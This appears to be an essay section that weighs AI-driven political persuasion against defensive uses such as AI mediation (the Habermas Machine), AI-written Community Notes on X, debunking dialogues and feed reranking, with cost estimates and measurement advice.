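
AI may even be more effective when people know it is AI. In experiments reported in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people felt less animosity toward the opposing side when they believed its message came from an AI. Attackers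 who pass their bots off as people would lose any such advantage, though it may be small or depend on the topic, since Boissin and colleagues found none for debunking.

AI persuasion that inflames conflict probably attracts more **funding** than persuasion that reduces it. A candidate who makes voters dislike his opponent wins the seat himself, but a calmer country benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to help, so each person has a reason to let someone else pay for it. Nobody appears to have spent anything like \$187 million on AI-made messages to reduce partisan hostility.

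AI also lowers the price of persuasion for defenders. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with traditional campaigning, counting both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. According to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), that paper estimates \$48 to \$75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and \$100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful but far smaller than one would expect from the price of generating text, because most of the money still goes on reaching people.

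Charities might also use AI to raise money. In an experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

### What defenders control

Trust is one asset that defenders have and attackers can't easily acquire. The Iranian operators had to invent seven journalists to borrow the credibility of small news outlets, while a church, school or public broadcaster can use its own name. It can do so for decades, but an invented journalist loses credibility once someone exposes him.

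People who want to reduce conflict may also have easier access to the best models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Anyone may use these models to calm people down, but people who want to inflame conflict may have to disguise their purpose or avoid the models that refuse. They also have to trust the company that runs the model not to read their instructions. The Russian operators' reports to their superiors became public because the company running their model read their instructions.

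The greatest potential asset for reducing conflict is control of the platforms. A platform can remove fake accounts and demote hostile posts for all its users, without recruiting volunteers. But the companies that own the platforms may not want to use this power for peace. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in revenue, and that companies are reluctant to antagonize powerful politicians.

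The argument that attackers face serious obstacles is weakest for those politicians. A foreign operator has to invent identities, evade bans and attract an audience. A senator who wants voters to despise the other party can use her own name and donors' money to reach people who already trust her. She doesn't need consent to run an ad, and a chatbot is unlikely to refuse to write it as long as its attacks on her opponents are true. Premise 4 therefore looks doubtful for foreign propagandists, who have to work hard to stay hidden, and much stronger for domestic politicians, who share their motive but face few of these obstacles.

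## What the balance implies for defensive use of AI

Premise 5 is that defenders cannot offset the advantage of those who inflame conflict. A senator who wants voters to despise the other party already has those voters' attention, so a defense against her has to reach them too, preferably without requiring them to opt in.

Researchers have tested several defenses, including truth constraints, models that refuse to promote conspiracy theories, feed reranking, debunking dialogues and simulated contact with an opponent played by an AI. Two other defenses depend on people who disagree approving the same text. In one, an AI mediates a group's disagreement, and in the other, it writes corrections to social media posts.

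### An AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator built mainly at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. The machine imitates a human mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept.

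A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes and usually involves five people, who never address each other directly.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system treats the predictions as votes and keeps the drafts that do best.
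4. The group ranks those drafts, and each person writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the group votes again.

The researchers first compared the machine with human mediators. In 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member wrote the group statements and could earn a generous bonus whenever the others preferred them. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, though, and a professional might well have beaten the machine.

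To see whether mediation left groups less divided, Tessler and colleagues subtracted the percentage of members on the less popular side of each question from the percentage on the more popular side. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides can add 40 points in a group of five, so the gain equals one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

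The AI may not be essential, since in an exploratory analysis people converged similarly when the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. But the machine can write a statement in seconds, compared with minutes for a person, and can serve any number of groups at once.

A mediator that seeks approval could side with the majority. The first statements gave minority opinions about as much weight as their share of the group (29 percent), and the revised statements gave them more (36 percent). People still moved toward the majority somewhat more often than away from it.

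The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not move, which may hint that mediation has the least effect where people are already firmly divided into two sides.

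All these results are about people's positions just after the discussions. Both Walter and Argyle et al. found that AI can bring positions closer without making people feel warmer toward opponents, so we can't assume that mediation reduces animosity. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group believes the same rumor, the group statement may repeat it.

Later work suggests that an ordinary chatbot can't replace hearing from other people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared people's conversations with language models to earlier deliberative polls, in which people read about an issue and then discuss it with each other. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31 scale points. The conversations, on the same questions, left the gap almost unchanged (+0.03).

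The main limit on mediation is people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI makes the mediator cheaper, but participants still have to read, write and come back. In most studies, researchers have also chosen who talks to whom. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) notes that this leaves open whether better conversations lead people to seek out opponents afterwards. A town council arguing over a housing plan could use a Habermas Machine now. The tool seems much less likely to reach the senator's voters, because most of them have no reason to spend an hour on it.

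### Corrections that both sides approve

Context notes reach people who haven't signed up for anything. On X, volunteer contributors write short notes that correct a post or add information to it, and other contributors rate them. Other users see a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

To work this out, the software fits a statistical model to all the ratings. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$ as

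$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's slant. If conservatives rate a note highly and liberals rate it poorly, the last term accounts for the ratings, and $i_n$ stays low. High ratings from both sides raise $i_n$, and X shows the note once $i_n$ is high enough. The software isn't given raters' politics, but the viewpoint it infers closely matches political ideology.

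Community Notes has always been short of volunteers. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 90 percent of notes never appeared publicly. In September 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes as well, although people still do all the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the team that runs the program, describes how this works.

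A new AI writer first has to pass quality checks on 50 notes. After that, its daily limit depends on the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A net rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

X's team runs the largest AI writer. It picks posts that users have flagged or asked about, researches them with two versions of the Grok model, and discards drafts that raters would probably dislike. If a note's first few ratings are bad enough, it deletes the note so that volunteers don't waste time on it. In June 2026, the system wrote 52 percent of the notes that X showed to the public, while using only 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings. The number of notes shown per day has risen by 86 percent since AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a visible note, 42 percent had no human-written note.

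*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a test by outsiders, who ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found the AI's notes more helpful on average. The advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters, and it shrank among the most partisan raters on either side.

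Yet X showed only 13.1 percent of these AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found nearly the reverse across the whole platform, where X showed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones. The difference probably comes from which posts each study compared. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, where people usually wrote theirs first and so collected more ratings. R Street looked at all notes, and people write many of theirs on posts that hardly anyone has flagged. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18). So AI notes seem to be at least as good as human ones, but timing strongly affects whether X shows them.

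Timing also limits what a note can achieve. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fall by 46 percent once a note appears. But the typical AI note takes six hours to get a verdict, according to R Street Institute, and the fastest feed available to AI writers delivers posts that are already about three hours old. If half of a post's reposts happened before the note appeared (an invented figure), the note would prevent only 23 percent of the total.

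Notes may help with paltering (misleading people with true statements), which truth constraints don't prevent. AI writers marked 80 percent of their notes as supplying missing context, compared with 60 percent for human writers. A note could point out that a true story about one corrupt official comes from 1994. Raters from both parties would still have to approve the note, which is hard to achieve on political topics. R Street found that X displayed 15.8 percent of AI notes on political topics and 5.7 percent of human ones.

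A correction can also make people angrier. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that received notes. After a note appeared, anger in the replies rose by 13.2 percent and moral outrage by 16.0 percent, apparently because readers were angry at whoever had misled them. If that person is a politician from the other party, the note might slow a falsehood while raising partisan animosity, though none of these studies measured feelings toward the parties.

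The system also still needs volunteers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warns that AI writers may affect people's willingness to contribute. So far, R Street has found no decline in the number of notes people write. Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft some notes that contributors then improve with ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

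### Comparing the defenses

The effects in this table use different scales, so the rows don't rank the defenses by strength.

| Defense | Whom it reaches | Immediate effect | How long it lasts | Main cost | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth constraints and refusals | Users of the models that have them | Much weaker promotion of conspiracy theories, but little protection from one-sided true stories | As long as the company keeps them | Training, and lost users who want fewer limits | The company decides what is true |
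| Debunking dialogues after an event | People who agree to talk | Belief falls about 7 points | Mixed results after one to two months | Recruiting people | The same AI can promote the theory |
| Feed reranking | Everyone who uses the feed | Animosity falls about 1.5 to 2 points | Probably as long as the ranking stays | Less use of some platforms | The owner can promote hostile posts instead |
| Synthetic contact | People who agree to talk | Warmth rises about 10 points among Democrats | About a fifth remains after a week | Recruiting people | The AI can play a repulsive opponent |
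| AI mediation | Small groups with an hour to spare | Agreement rises 8 points; effect on feelings unknown | Unknown | Participants' time | The organizer picks the questions |
| AI-written context notes | Everyone who sees the post | 46% fewer reposts from then on, but angrier replies | As long as the note stays up | Volunteers' ratings | A few writers choose what to correct |

The defenses with the largest effects on individuals work only if people agree to a conversation. Reranking and notes work without that consent but have a smaller effect on each person.

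### How many people would have to accept?

The accounting formula gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a hostile campaign shows one million people a false story about the other party plotting a shooting, half of them take it in, and their belief in it rises by 1 point out of 100. The half and the 1 point are both invented, but the half is plausible. Within a week of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, according to a survey that Costello and colleagues cite.

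Defenders then offer the same million people a debunking dialogue, which lowers belief by 12 points, roughly the effect that experiments found among people who were unsure about a theory. Let $a$ be the share who accept, and let $p_h$ and $p_d$ be the shares of the hostile and debunking effects that remain after a month. The two efforts cancel when

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times p_h = 1{,}000{,}000 \times a \times 12 \times p_d$$

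which gives

$$a = \frac{0.5}{12} \times \frac{p_h}{p_d}$$

The persistence figures below are also invented. The last column uses the smaller 7-point effect that researchers found in the days after a shooting.

| Hostile effect left after a month | Debunking effect left after a month | Acceptance needed (12-point dialogue) | Acceptance needed (7-point dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | All | 1.4% | 2.4% |
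| One third | One third | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| All | One third | 12.5% | 21.4% |

How long debunking lasts is enough by itself to change the answer ninefold. The first row is the most favorable to defenders, and it isn't absurd, since the effects of debunking lasted at least two months in the original experiments. But real acceptance rates are even lower. Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with an AI about a political issue. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages.

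Their prices also allow a rough estimate of the offense-defense ratio. Each of those conversations cost about \$3.67, including the ads, the payments and the AI. In the middle row, defenders need about 42,000 conversations, which would cost \$153,000. The hostile campaign's million views would cost \$50,000 at the highest price Chen and colleagues considered, so defenders have to spend about three times as much as attackers. In the first row, the costs are almost equal.

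The result depends heavily on the invented 1-point effect of the hostile story. If the story moves people by only 0.2 points, an acceptance rate of 0.8 percent is enough in the middle row, and even the Meta ads exceeded that rate. Most political ads have tiny effects, so an effect that small is quite possible.

Defenders could also find people who already want to talk. X users often tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true, without being paid to do so. People might accept a debunking dialogue much more often if they could open it with one tap from a suspicious post than if an unsolicited ad offered it. Those who ask are probably less convinced than those who don't, but in the experiments, debunking also worked on doubters.

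A platform could also shrink the hostile story's audience. If it moves the story so far down the feed that only a quarter of people take it in, every acceptance rate in the table halves.

### Answering messages or changing systems

Defenders therefore have to choose how to divide their resources between countering hostile messages one by one and changing the systems that carry them.

Answering individual messages sometimes works. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 AI-written replies under tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Among tweets with at least ten views, the replies cut engagement by more than 20 percent. Lower engagement is useful if it keeps a tweet from spreading, but it doesn't show what readers thought of refugees afterwards. Replies can also provoke people. *Understanding Counterspeech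 for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) reviewed research on replies to hate speech and found that some studies reported less hate afterwards and others reported more.

The evidence for this strategy is strongest when a person holds a specific false belief, as in the debunking experiments. The effects may also extend slightly to other conspiracy beliefs. A month after the Kirk experiment, people who had taken part in a debunking dialogue scored 3.3 points lower than others on a general measure of conspiracy thinking, but they were no less likely to suspect a conspiracy behind a later shooting.

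For reducing general dislike of political opponents, the evidence favors changing systems such as feeds over treating individuals. The effects of depolarization treatments fade within weeks and boosters add little, while a feed reaches people every day. Stray's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues for reranking mostly because of this difference.

Context notes combine the two strategies. Each note answers one post, but the platform shows it to every reader of that post and decides whose approval the note needs.

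Whether premise 5 is true therefore depends on who is defending. A charity with a chatbot probably can't offset a campaign that reaches millions of people without their seeking it out. A large platform has a much better chance, since it can cut the campaign's audience and make everyone else's feed less inflammatory on the same day, though it can't control what the senator puts on television. The platform's advantage is still partly a guess, because the evidence comes from browser extensions and not from a platform that reranked all its users' feeds.

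### Is it still manipulation?

Someone who sends millions of people persuasive messages to make them less hostile is still trying to change their minds without being asked. A good purpose isn't enough to justify this, since most propagandists think their purpose is good too.

In conversations, defenders should ask for consent and state their aim. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect only slightly, so defenders have no strong practical reason to hide this aim. Personalized replies raise a further problem because the AI may study people's past posts. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), which used Reddit users' comment histories this way, recommends limits on profiling, human review, and a way for people to opt out.

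Consent is harder to get for a feed. A platform could ask each user, but the people with the most animosity might be the most likely to decline. One defense of reranking is that every algorithmic feed already ranks posts, and hardly anyone consented to the current ranking. A company could at least publish its criteria and let people switch. Some of Stray's colleagues are building GreenEarth, which would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose among feeds of this kind.

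### Turning the tools around

The experiments on conspiracy theories showed that new instructions are enough to turn a defensive chatbot into an offensive one. This is a weak reason for defenders to give up chatbots, because attackers can get their own whether or not anyone builds defensive ones.

The worry is more serious for feeds. An outsider can't rerank X for hundreds of millions of people, but a new owner could take over a system that recognizes hostile posts and tell it to promote them. Building the defense would save that owner a good deal of work. (Platforms already predict what people will react to, so it might not save all that much.)

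Context notes are harder to use for attack. A hostile note would need approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and X publishes both the ratings and the code that scores them, so outsiders can check the results. An attacker could more easily write accurate notes about one party's lies and ignore the other's.

### Peace on whose terms?

Calming people can protect an unjust order. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several critics who have made a version of this argument about the Habermas Machine. Volpe objects that designing a system to maximize agreement is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that such technology takes the politics out of political decisions.

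The machine's designers have a partial answer, which is that its statements can record a disagreement instead of hiding it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes common ground as what people accept for the sake of the conversation, even if they don't personally believe it. A group might agree on exactly where its members disagree and then vote.

The citizens' assembly also gives some evidence that mediation doesn't always protect the status quo. After the discussions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77 to 85 percent. But asylum seekers did not take part, and a procedure that is fair to its participants can still produce an unfair result for people who are absent.

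A reasonable rule for feeds is to demote hatred of ordinary people but not accusations against the powerful. This can be hard to apply, because "They are all thieves" might refer to a cabinet or to everyone who voted for it, and a language model will sometimes misclassify it.

### Who decides what counts as conflict

Whoever sets up a defensive system makes that guess for everyone. Palomo Hernández argues that even the choice of training data and the method of combining preferences build in a view of what deliberation is for.

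On X, much of this power belongs to one company, which owns the platform, trains Grok and runs the AI that writes half of the visible notes. Miller and colleagues reply that their AI writer uses the same public interface and is subject to the same limits as any other, and that volunteers decide which notes appear. Both points matter, but volunteers can only rate the notes they get. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The people who configure those accounts have a lot of influence over which falsehoods get corrected, and in which languages.

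Requiring approval from both sides limits this influence better than asking the owner to be neutral. But two large parties can still agree on something false or cruel about a small minority, and the minority may have too few raters to stop them.

### Whether companies will act

None of this helps if platforms would rather keep people angry. On average across the three platforms they studied, Stray and colleagues found roughly what their paper's title describes, less polarization without a loss of engagement. But Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, which is unlikely to encourage Facebook to adopt a calmer feed. He suspects that X was the exception because it had become so infuriating that a calmer feed came as a relief.

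The losses were small, however, at less than half a minute a day on each. Companies also adopt defenses that suit them. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced systems that resemble Community Notes. Meta introduced its notes as it stopped paying professional fact-checkers in the United States, so its motive may have been partly to save money or avoid blame. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories suggest that a model maker can at least stay in business while its model refuses such requests.

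### What a deployment should measure

A company or charity that uses AI to reduce conflict should keep a random group of people out of the program for comparison. Otherwise it can't tell whether a drop in hostility came from the program or from something else, such as the end of an election campaign.

Anyone using AI defensively should measure dislike of the other party's ordinary supporters separately from support for violence and for undemocratic practices, because treatments in the depolarization megastudy sometimes improved one and worsened another. An average is also a poor measure of support for violence, because most people give answers near zero. Counting the few who give high ratings would be more useful, as would tracking threats and harassment on the platform.

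These measurements should continue for at least several weeks after people's last contact with the AI. The analysis should compare everyone in the original random groups, including people who declined the conversation or quit halfway. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 survey responses at sign-up but only 3,739 in the final survey, so anyone running a deployment should expect many participants to drop out. They should also measure effects on people who aren't participants, because the angry replies under corrected posts came from people who had never agreed to take part.

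Detecting small effects requires very large groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.03 standard deviations, about what reranking achieved, a simple comparison needs roughly 17,000 people in each group. If only a third of the effect remains after a month, detecting it then takes about 157,000 per group. A charity will rarely have that many participants, but a large platform could enroll them in an afternoon.
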